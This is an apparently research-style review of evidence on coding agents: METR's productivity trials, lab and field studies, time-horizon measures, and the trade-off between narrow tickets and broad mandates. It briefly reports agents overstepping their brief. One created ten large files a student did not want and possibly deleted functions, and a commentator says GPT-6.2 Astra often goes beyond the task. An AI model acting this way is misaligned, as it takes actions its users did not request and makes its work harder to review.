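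Self-reported gains are much larger now. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which was reviewing the company's internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. It also pointed out that a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

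The two figures could both be right, since a researcher can write code 12 times as fast and still wait for an experiment to finish. But the 2025 trial is a good reason not to plan around the higher figure. Subtracting the error that METR found wouldn't correct the polls, because that error comes from 16 people using much weaker tools.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with the same basic design. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and said in the same post that they did not trust them. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

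| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change among returning developers looks large, from 119 minutes with AI to 82 on a task that takes 100 by hand. But six of the original 16 did not return, and both of the new intervals include zero. Many of the new developers worked on smaller, younger projects, where the first trial's analysis of causes would predict more help from AI, but their measured saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

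Developers came to rely on AI between the two trials. More of them refused to take part in the second, since they would have had to do about half of their tasks, chosen at random, without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) that they had kept back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI saves the most time for the developers who refused and on the tasks that were kept back, the trial underestimated the time saved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI and so probably added to the underestimate.

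The direction of the other errors is less certain. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers who used agents often did something unrelated while they waited and then found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make AI look too slow, and forgetting the time spent steering would make it look too fast. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

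METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, though its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. It expects the bias to be limited, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing.

That last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because a few long tasks can account for most of the time saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 6%, and one task that would take her 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits all eleven, AI cuts her total from 40 hours to about 21. If she leaves out the long one, the measured saving is only 6%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that might take two hours with AI and 20 without, because it would be too painful to lose the coin flip.

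The 20 hours and the two hours were that participant's own guesses, and the first trial had shown how poor such guesses can be. It therefore matters whether developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examines this using METR's published data. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others.

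This suggests that the forecasts contained some information but were greatly exaggerated, since an hour is 25% of even a four-hour task. The evidence is thin, though. TFD tried more than one way of dividing the tasks, found that higher cutoffs gave bigger differences, and reports no margins of error. The largest estimated time saving for any developer was 25%, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is partly luck.

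TFD makes a rough correction for the missing work. It assumes that half of the work is missing, that AI would have helped more with that half by the difference between the two kinds of task, and that some of the missing people resemble the developer with the largest gain. This gives a saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean toward a high figure and does not present the 20% as a best guess. Even so, the assumptions don't allow for tasks that take a tenth of the time with AI, and METR's data can't show how common those are because developers kept them out.

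### Later experiments

METR considered several ways around the problem. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more developers to accept random assignment. Randomizing by developer instead of by task would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but someone who won't give up AI for half of her tasks is even less likely to give it up for all of them. A third option is to give everyone the same task.

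METR tried that option in a pilot published at the end of November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) as much as possible. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. After about 4.4 hours, the Fable 5 group had matched what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

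The pilot avoids the main faults of the follow-up because everyone could use AI and nobody picked the task. Limiting *active* time also avoids having to decide how to count an agent's running time. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working by hand. Fable 5 would make people 3.6 times as fast as working by hand if Opus 4.6 already made them twice as fast, but 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all. The pilot also used a single task with a score that a computer can measure, and agents can check their own work most easily on tasks of that kind.

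Other field experiments have found either a significant increase in merged pull requests or no significant change, according to the review of earlier work in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). The paper's own study found that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests, but the engineers chose whether to adopt them, so the comparison was not randomized.

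The trials are also dated. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) argues that every earlier productivity study, including METR's, examined autocomplete or chat. This is slightly overstated, because METR's developers used Cursor's agent features in 55% of the tasks where they could use AI, but those were interactive agents running on early-2025 models. METR's follow-up was closer to current practice because many participants had begun using Claude Code or Codex, but their use of these tools also meant METR could no longer measure their time properly.

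### What the trials leave out

The trials' biggest limitation for choosing between tickets and mandates is that developers had to define each task before the coin flip, a rule METR set to make the timing fair. In the first trial, they also had to keep each task under about two hours, so everything AI did in that trial was scoped delegation or less. An agent with a mandate finds its own tasks, so a trial that requires the list in advance cannot include one. One participant in the first trial reported holding back large, open-ended projects because they were hard to package as tasks, although AI might have helped more with them.

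Such a trial also could not measure a project like the Bun rewrite, because nobody would have attempted it without AI and there would be no unaided time to compare against. Supporters of broad mandates can accept all of METR's results and still argue that the gains come from work such trials can't measure.

The trials also give little support to scoped tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, using AI took more time than it saved. The tasks were short and the developers were experts, so they could do the work quickly by hand, while checking the AI's work against strict standards took a long time. Choosing suitable tickets is supposed to prevent this, as the .NET team at Microsoft learned to do. METR's developers were free to use AI only where it saved time, but they misjudged where that was.

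### A trial of tickets against mandates

A better trial would give every developer AI and randomize how they delegate. Several software teams would each list problems they care about, such as customers losing access to their accounts, and say how they would recognize an improvement. The researchers would draw some of these problems at random, so that teams could not leave out the awkward ones, and randomly assign each to one of three groups. In the first group, the developer may give agents only tickets. In the second, she must give an agent the whole problem as a mandate. In the third, she may delegate however she thinks best.

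The third group is needed because a company that allows mandates doesn't have to use them for everything. The difference between the first and third groups shows what the company would lose under a tickets-only rule. With only the first two groups, researchers might find that mandates do worse on average and miss the few problems where a sensible developer would have used one and gained a great deal.

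The first two groups should differ only in scope. All three groups would use the same models and the same number of agents, with the same authority, perhaps to open pull requests but not to merge or deploy them. Every problem would also get the same amount of human attention, say eight hours, including colleagues' review time. Otherwise, mandates could seem to need less human attention simply because they push work onto reviewers.

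The groups would end up doing different tasks, so the researchers would have to compare results instead of times. Two months later, engineers from another team, who don't know which group each problem was in, would examine everything that reached users and estimate how many hours of a developer's work it was worth, subtracting for harm such as a less secure login page. The researchers would count every problem in the group it was assigned to, even if the developer gave up or quietly switched methods. Otherwise, unfinished tasks would cause the same trouble as in the follow-up.

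METR's first trial, in 2025, gives a rough idea of how many problems the new trial would need. With 246 tasks, it measured the effect of AI to within a factor of about 1.17 in either direction. If results in the new trial varied as much from problem to problem, it would need about 1,300 problems across two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, but only about 25 to detect a doubling. Broad problems probably vary more. If the spread were twice as large, detecting a doubling would take about 100 problems, or 150 for three groups. At eight hours per problem and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, 150 problems would cost $180,000 in developers' pay, compared with about $74,000 for the first trial. Computing and the judges' time would be extra.

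The claim that mandates are worth several times as much as tickets is therefore fairly cheap to test, and a company that spends millions on AI tools could afford it. But such a test could easily miss rare accidents. If one mandate in 200 caused serious damage, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such damage in a group of 50 mandates.

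## What changes when developers move from assistants to agents

METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it. Few companies still face that choice, because most of their developers already have autocomplete or chat. Companies now have to decide whether to hand more of the work to an agent. Several research groups have studied that step, some in laboratory experiments with students and others in the records of companies and open-source projects.

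Nearly all of these studies vary the tool but not the task. In the laboratory studies, participants with an agent got the same assignment as those with an assistant, and the agent wrote the code. Most of the field researchers, like Demirer and colleagues, knew which tool people used but not what they asked it to do. The studies are therefore good evidence about letting an agent work alone on a ticket, but much weaker evidence about letting it choose the ticket.

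### Copilot against an agent

For *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Three-quarters of them had at least three years of professional programming experience. In random order, each spent 40 minutes on a problem with Copilot's autocomplete and chat, and 40 minutes on a similar problem with OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some had to fix a bug or add a feature in a large public codebase, and others had to collect data from the web and analyze it. The researchers picked problems that agents had not solved on their own.

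With Copilot, 25% of the students' solutions were correct, compared with 60% with the agent. Students who got the answer right spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. But the agent's working time brought the total to 27.9 minutes, so the students did less work but didn't finish any sooner. A developer who filled all the waiting time with similar tasks would finish about 2.2 tasks in the time one takes (27.9 ÷ 12.5). The students had only one problem at a time, and one student described "just kind of sitting there".

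The figures for effort are less reliable than the figures for correct answers. They are based on about five people who succeeded with Copilot and twelve who succeeded with the agent. Chen and colleagues also counted the whole session as effort with Copilot, but with the agent they counted only the time between it stopping and restarting, which left out time spent reading the code while it worked. But the five who succeeded with Copilot were probably stronger programmers or had easier problems, which would make Copilot look quicker than it was. Three of the four researchers worked at the company that makes OpenHands.

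Much of the saving came from chores that the agent did without being asked. With Copilot, participants installed the right software versions themselves, which took one of them about eight minutes, then ran the code and pasted error messages back into the chat. Most participants copied the assignment into whichever tool they had, so the gain didn't require a broader goal than the one the researchers had written.

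Even so, most of the students did not agree that they would go on using OpenHands over Copilot. The students rated the agent clearly better on only two of six questions: whether it let them do new things and whether it took less mental effort. Several complained that the agent did more than they wanted. One had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each, and another had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file.

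### What people understand of code they did not write

In the same experiment, 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding with an exam instead. In that study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their files and offered at most five lines of generic code, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

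Nobody told the students an exam would follow. Mostly from memory, they answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed. Then they had 20 minutes to add colored symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help.

The agent group had built better games in less time, but it scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions and did only slightly better at adding the new features. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each student's first version, the agent group did worse at adding features. That last comparison is shaky because a student who built an equally good game with so little help was probably a better programmer to begin with, and the short quiz on prior knowledge can only partly correct for this.

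Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, prior knowledge made no difference to the quality of the game but still predicted who understood it. A manager who looked only at the finished games could not have known which students understood their work.

Careful review helped somewhat. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing their next request. These groups had seven and six students, and the careful reviewers had known more at the start. The careful reviewers still scored below the chatbot group's average, so reading code may not fully replace writing it.

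The experiment probably overstates what a working developer loses by switching, because the chatbot it used for comparison refused to write more than five lines of code, unlike the assistants most developers use. Developers also rarely have to extend a program without the agent that wrote it. The exam matters more as a sign of how well people can check an agent's work. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) shows why that is important. It compared an agent with a chatbot on scripts for economic analysis. The agent cost 3.4 times as much to run. It removed almost all the failures where a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of those where a script runs and returns a wrong number. Most of the remaining errors are therefore ones that only a careful reader would notice, and the people who delegated the writing have become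 less familiar with the code. That loss matters more with a mandate than with a ticket, because reviewing a mandate takes more knowledge of the code.

### Projects that already used AI

Agarwal and colleagues studied open-source projects before and after their first agent-written pull request. They split the projects into 401 with no sign of earlier use of an AI editor such as Cursor, and 117 where a settings file or similar trace showed that somebody had used one. They matched both groups with projects of similar history and activity that had not adopted an agent, and compared how the projects developed month by month.

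After adopting agents, projects that had not used an AI editor before made 36% more commits and added 77% more lines of code. Projects that had used one made 3% more commits and added 6% fewer lines, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The standard errors imply a range for commits of about +23% to +51% in the first group and −14% to +23% in the second, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be noise. The second group made 16–28% more commits around the time of adoption, but by the sixth month it was making 35% fewer than matched projects.

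Code quality worsened both in projects new to AI and in projects that had already used AI editors. Agarwal and colleagues measured "cognitive complexity", a score that rises when code has many nested conditions and is hard to follow. It rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 18% and 19%, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The projects that had already used AI editors therefore ended up with more complex code and no lasting increase in output.

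The comparison between the groups has several weaknesses. Projects with AI editors were much busier, with a median of 740 pull requests against 122, and a busy project may gain less from agents because its maintainers already have a queue to review. They were also compared with only 73 matched projects. By 2025 editors such as Cursor included their own agents, so some of these projects may have moved from one agent to another. Their complexity was already significantly above that of their matches two months before the first agent-written pull request, so the agent cannot have caused all of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this last problem.

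Two more studies of public projects found that gains fade or that more tools add little. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He et al., 2025) found that projects that adopted Cursor had lost their gain in output by the third month. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) looked at 233 projects that added a second agent and found that the merge rate fell by 12 percentage points. The second agent may have written weaker proposals.

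### Companies that moved to agents

Studies inside companies are more favorable. Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way of generating code. Sarkar compared 24 organizations that had used Cursor before the agent existed with eight that did not use it during the study. Schulz (2025), Cursor's president, reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that merged pull requests rose 39% in the first group relative to the trend in the second. The share of changes that teams later reverted did not change significantly.

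This is close to the step from assistant to agent, because the 24 organizations already had Cursor's autocomplete. But 32 organizations is a small sample, and a good half-year at a few large customers could change the result a lot. The data also come from the company selling the agent, although an outside academic analyzed them.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of Microsoft has a clearer starting point, because Copilot, which included an agent mode, had been in engineers' editors for years when the company introduced two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. The researchers took engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it, based on the output of colleagues who never adopted one. Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24% more than predicted (uncertainty range 14.5% to 33.7%). The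 gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a decline small enough that it could be due to chance.

As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025. This showed a change of −1%, so adopters had not already been pulling ahead. The method cannot rule out that adopters started a busier project in January, when they began using the tool.

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more. This rise in output with use, called a dose-response relationship, often makes a causal claim more believable. Here it could also mean that people open the tool more often when they have more code to write.

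Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to rule out that explanation for the older kind of tool. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared weeks in which the same engineer spent similar time coding. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more with moderate use and 41% more with heavy use. Using Copilot in Word or Outlook had almost no relationship with pull requests, and an engineer's use of coding Copilot barely predicted teammates' output, so general enthusiasm for AI and team deadlines are unlikely explanations. The method still assumes that engineers don't use Copilot more in weeks when their tasks are easier, which Heilman and colleagues say they cannot test directly.

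Together, the two Microsoft studies weaken the case that the agent itself explains the steep curve. When Heilman and colleagues counted days of use, as the command-line study did, engineers completed 54% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot in the editor on four or more days. The increase for command-line agents was about the same, at 50%. The curves therefore don't show that delegating more work adds anything beyond frequent use of an assistant. The 24% figure is better evidence that it does, because the colleagues in the comparison group could also use Copilot in their editors.

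### Why the estimates differ

| Who moved to agents | What they had before | Change | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 open-source projects | No sign of an AI editor | +36% | Commits per project |
| 117 open-source projects | An AI editor | +3% | Commits per project |
| 24 organizations using Cursor | Cursor, before the agent was the default | +39% | Merged pull requests |
| Microsoft engineers | Copilot in the editor | +24% | Merged pull requests per engineer |

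Earlier experience with AI cannot explain all of this. Microsoft's engineers had used it for years and still gained, unlike the open-source projects with AI editors. Better tools explain part of it, since most of those projects adopted agents in mid-2025, while the Microsoft engineers used the models of early 2026. Demirer and colleagues also found larger effects with each generation of tools. But the study of Cursor's agent, which was released in November 2024, has the highest figure of the four.

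What the researchers counted probably matters as much. The Microsoft figure covers people who took up the tool, while the open-source figures cover everyone working on a project. If a fifth of a project's output comes from people who adopt agents, and each of them produces 24% more, the whole project produces only about 5% more. So 3% and 24% could both be right. In a project with only one or two active developers, the two measures would be nearly the same, which might be why the smaller projects without AI editors showed a large gain.

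Self-selection probably inflates the company figures. It probably had the opposite effect in METR's follow-up trial, where the keenest AI users stayed away. The Microsoft estimate is based on people who adopted an agent in the first week, and they probably had the most to gain. Microsoft would be unwise to expect the same 24% gain from the engineers who ignored the tool for four months.

All the company studies count merged pull requests, a measure that favors small, frequent changes. Heilman and colleagues checked whether engineers were splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, but found that pull requests touching seven or more files rose by 70% in weeks of heavy use. Sarkar found no significant change in the average size of a merged pull request. Splitting therefore seems to be a minor problem. But with the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their production model,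 24% more pull requests would lead to only about 11% more releases, and 39% more to about 16%.

### Which findings bear on scope

The size of pull requests did not change in Sarkar's study, which is some evidence that agents were not yet leading developers to hand over broader goals, at least with Cursor's early agent. The requests developers made are further evidence. About 61% of opening messages asked the agent to implement something, and LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) lists sample prompts such as splitting up large files, adding documentation and running test suites, which are the kind of tasks a ticket would describe. However, the average size of pull requests would not reveal a broad goal pursued through many small changes.

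According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, experienced developers in Sarkar's data accepted the agent's code more often and were more likely to ask for a plan before any code. People who planned first also had higher acceptance rates. With autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more. This fits the idea that deciding and specifying the work is the scarce skill, though Schulz suggests that senior developers may instead just have better-scoped tasks.

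The most direct comparison comes from *Sharp Tools* (2025), in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 open-source developers use Cursor's agent on real issues. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others worked with it to split the issue into parts and assigned them one by one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that the agent resolved only about half of the tasks. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the main barrier was that the agent lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project. A developer who splits up the issue can supply that knowledge at each step. The comparison is limited, however, because participants picked both the issue and the method. Even a whole issue is also still a ticket, so the study compares smaller tickets with larger ones.

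*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* examines a related question in a larger sample. Git, the system that stores a project's history, records separately who wrote a change and who committed it. Reviewers merged about 48% of pull requests when the agent did both, 64% when a person committed the agent's work, and 82% when a person was recorded in both roles. The gap between the first and last groups remained when the researchers compared pull requests with similar numbers of commits. Human involvement may improve the changes, but people also probably put their names to changes they already want, often in projects where they have some say over what gets merged.

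Personal habits make it harder to compare broad delegations with narrow ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey covering 11 kinds of development work, found that the autonomy developers reported granting varied much more from person to person than across kinds of work. If the same is true of scope, such comparisons in company records mostly compare the people who delegate. Someone who delegates broadly may also know the code better, write better tests or care less about quality.

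Cursor has since worked with Sarkar on a second study, covering 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, to find out whether better models lead developers to do more of the same tasks or to attempt work that was previously out of reach. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that better AI leads to greater demand for AI, but demand could rise in either case.

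### How to settle it

Companies could test the effect of moving to agents without taking AI away from anyone. At Microsoft, engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cannot tell whether these engineers influenced one another or were just alike. But a company could try to use any such influence by randomly choosing some teams for demonstrations and training while every team keeps access to the tools.

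Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of engineers on the teams chosen for training take up agents, compared with 30% on the others, and that the chosen teams ship 6% more. If the training affects output only through the tool, the extra 30 percentage points of adoption produced the extra 6%, so the agent raised output by about 20% (6 ÷ 0.30) among the engineers whom the training persuaded to use it. This design would avoid the dropouts that spoiled METR's follow-up, because nobody has to give up a tool. Researchers could also question engineers about their own merged code, as Balepur and colleagues did with students, to see how the extra output affects their understanding of the code.

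Testing the effect of scope needs a different experiment, and a small laboratory study could come before a full trial comparing tickets with mandates. Chen and colleagues gave every participant a fully specified assignment. They could repeat the study but give half of the participants only the complaint behind the assignment, such as "customers can't get back into their accounts", without mentioning plus signs. If the agent's lead over the assistant grows when the brief is vague, then letting the agent choose the problem adds a separate benefit. If the lead shrinks, the agent's advantage depends on somebody having written the ticket.

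If such a difference is as large as the agent's advantage, detecting it takes about four times as many participants as detecting the advantage, or 80 instead of 20. Chen and colleagues gave each student a $35 gift card, so 80 participants would cost $2,800 at that rate.

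## How success changes as tasks grow longer or vaguer

The break-even calculations for tickets and mandates used a fixed chance of success for the agent. In practice, that chance tends to fall as tasks get longer and as requests get vaguer. If it falls steeply, a mandate is unlikely to reach the 69% success rate it needed in the earlier example, but if it falls gently and better models keep raising it, mandates may soon be worth using.

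Long tasks are often vague too, but the Bun rewrite was a very long job with a precise goal, while "make the login page nicer" might take an hour and leave almost every decision to whoever does it. Researchers have measured the effect of length much more thoroughly than the effect of vagueness.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of length is the *time horizon*, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

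METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took them between one second and 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve, which has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length.

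METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. But tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, that the model reached 80% success only on tasks of up to 25 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks, 39% of four-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

Success falls more slowly as tasks get longer than it would if a long task were a chain of short ones, each with the same independent risk of failure. In that case, GPT-5 would complete only 9% of eight-hour tasks, but 88% of 25-minute tasks, more than it actually did. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so an agent fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. Length is therefore only a rough guide to whether an agent will complete a particular task.

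The horizon has grown very fast, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and the 2025 paper, when it was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure a METR researcher explains in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with Opus 4.5's horizon, because 40 hours is about eight times as long and three doublings at that pace take just under 11 months.

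### Doubts about the measure

Long horizons are hard to measure. METR's update added tasks that it *estimated* would take people far longer than the original ones, so errors in those estimates become errors in the horizon. In April, Lee (2026) had already suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

The stronger objection is that benchmark tasks are unlike ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's results with records from inside AI companies. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% chance of completing four-hour tasks. On real work, Naam estimates that the task length with an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Using forecasters' estimates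 of the task lengths newer models can handle on the benchmark, Naam calculates that it overstates real performance by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

Part of that gap comes from how METR measures human time. A skilled programmer who is new to a project may need up to ten times as long as someone who works on it every day, and METR uses the newcomer's time. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam attributes much of the remainder to the need for tasks that a computer can grade as right or wrong, which favors tidy problems over messy ones. The two sets of figures also rest on different methods of estimating task length, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap this wide would be hard to explain away.

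### What agents complete at OpenAI

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which the company published on 18 November 2026. It estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, similar to the slope of METR's curve for GPT-5. But a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures reaches 50% success at a little over two hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the task length at 50% success doubled roughly every five months. Two points are not much to fit a curve to, but the result agrees with Naam's finding of slower progress on OpenAI's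 real work than METR's trend predicts.

The ten-ticket mandate in the earlier example covered 20 hours of work and had to succeed 69% of the time to match the tickets. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would complete about 64% of 20-hour tasks, which is nearly enough, whereas extending OpenAI's October curve to 20 hours gives about 20%. Both figures assume a precisely stated goal, so neither accounts for failures caused by vagueness.

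Delegating tickets looks worthwhile even on OpenAI's numbers. If specifying and reviewing a task takes 35 minutes, as in the example, delegating a three-hour task saves time on average whenever the agent succeeds more than 19% of the time. This assumes the developer can recognize a failure, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

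The kind of work affected success more than its length did. OpenAI gives some of the rates below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, adds two more from the same research.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
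| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

By broader category, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Tasks in these categories probably differ in length too, so the comparison is not clean. The table also does not rank tasks from precise to vague. Serving code usually has a clear purpose, but agents failed at it three times out of four, perhaps because a fast and reliable serving system is hard to build.

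OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Such changes could raise the success rate, as people learn what agents are good at and give them more suitable tasks, or lower it, as people impressed by a new model give it harder ones. OpenAI could test this by giving October's agents the tasks researchers delegated in March.

### Requests that leave things out

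A vague request leaves open decisions that the person cares about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes the full ticket for the password form 70% of the time. If the developer instead sends a one-line complaint that leaves five decisions open, and the agent guesses her preference correctly on each one 90% of the time, the chance that everything is right falls to 0.7 × 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten open decisions, it falls to 24%.

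Writing the full ticket took her ten minutes, and handling the job that way took 71 minutes on average. If the complaint takes two minutes to write and leaves five decisions open, her expected time is

2 + 25 + 0.587 × 120 = 97 minutes.

She has saved eight minutes of writing but lost 26 minutes overall. Now suppose the agent asks her about all five decisions and each answer takes her two minutes. The success rate returns to 70% and her expected time is 73 minutes, almost the same as with the ticket. In this example, it hardly matters whether she supplies the details before the agent starts or while it works.

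That only helps if the agent detects that information is missing. Ambig-SWE, a 2025 benchmark, tested this by removing details from real GitHub issues and letting agents question a simulated user who had the missing information. Asking questions helped considerably, but models at the time were poor at distinguishing complete requests from incomplete ones. An agent that doesn't notice a gap will guess, and the developer won't discover the guess until review, if at all.

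Newer models are not necessarily better at interpreting requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it often goes beyond the task. This is one commentator's judgment, based partly on other users' reactions, not a measurement. It does suggest that problem-solving and the ability to interpret requests can improve at different speeds.

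Even careful tickets leave things out, because much of what a contributor needs to know is in the project, not in the request. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured one sign of this by checking 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code that the agent had not touched, such as a function it should have used. About 6.5% of comments contained such a name, and the odds rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses many such references. Human contributors' pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the problem is not limited to agents.

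Teams can write some of this knowledge down in an instruction file, as the .NET team did. Farrag cites other researchers who found that such files barely changed agents' success on benchmark tasks and made the agents more expensive to run, and that adding one raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. A file that tells an agent how to build a project it otherwise can't build probably helps much more than one that repeats what the agent could read in the code.

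### Work that no computer can check

A broad mandate also requires judgments that can't be checked automatically, such as which cause of lost accounts to fix first. This difficulty is separate from missing detail. Even if a person described exactly what she wanted from a research plan, nobody could write a test to distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when a program can recognize success.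 If that explains these weaker results, faster progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to the judgments a mandate requires.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. People graded the results against a detailed list of requirements, using the standard they expect from colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of them and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

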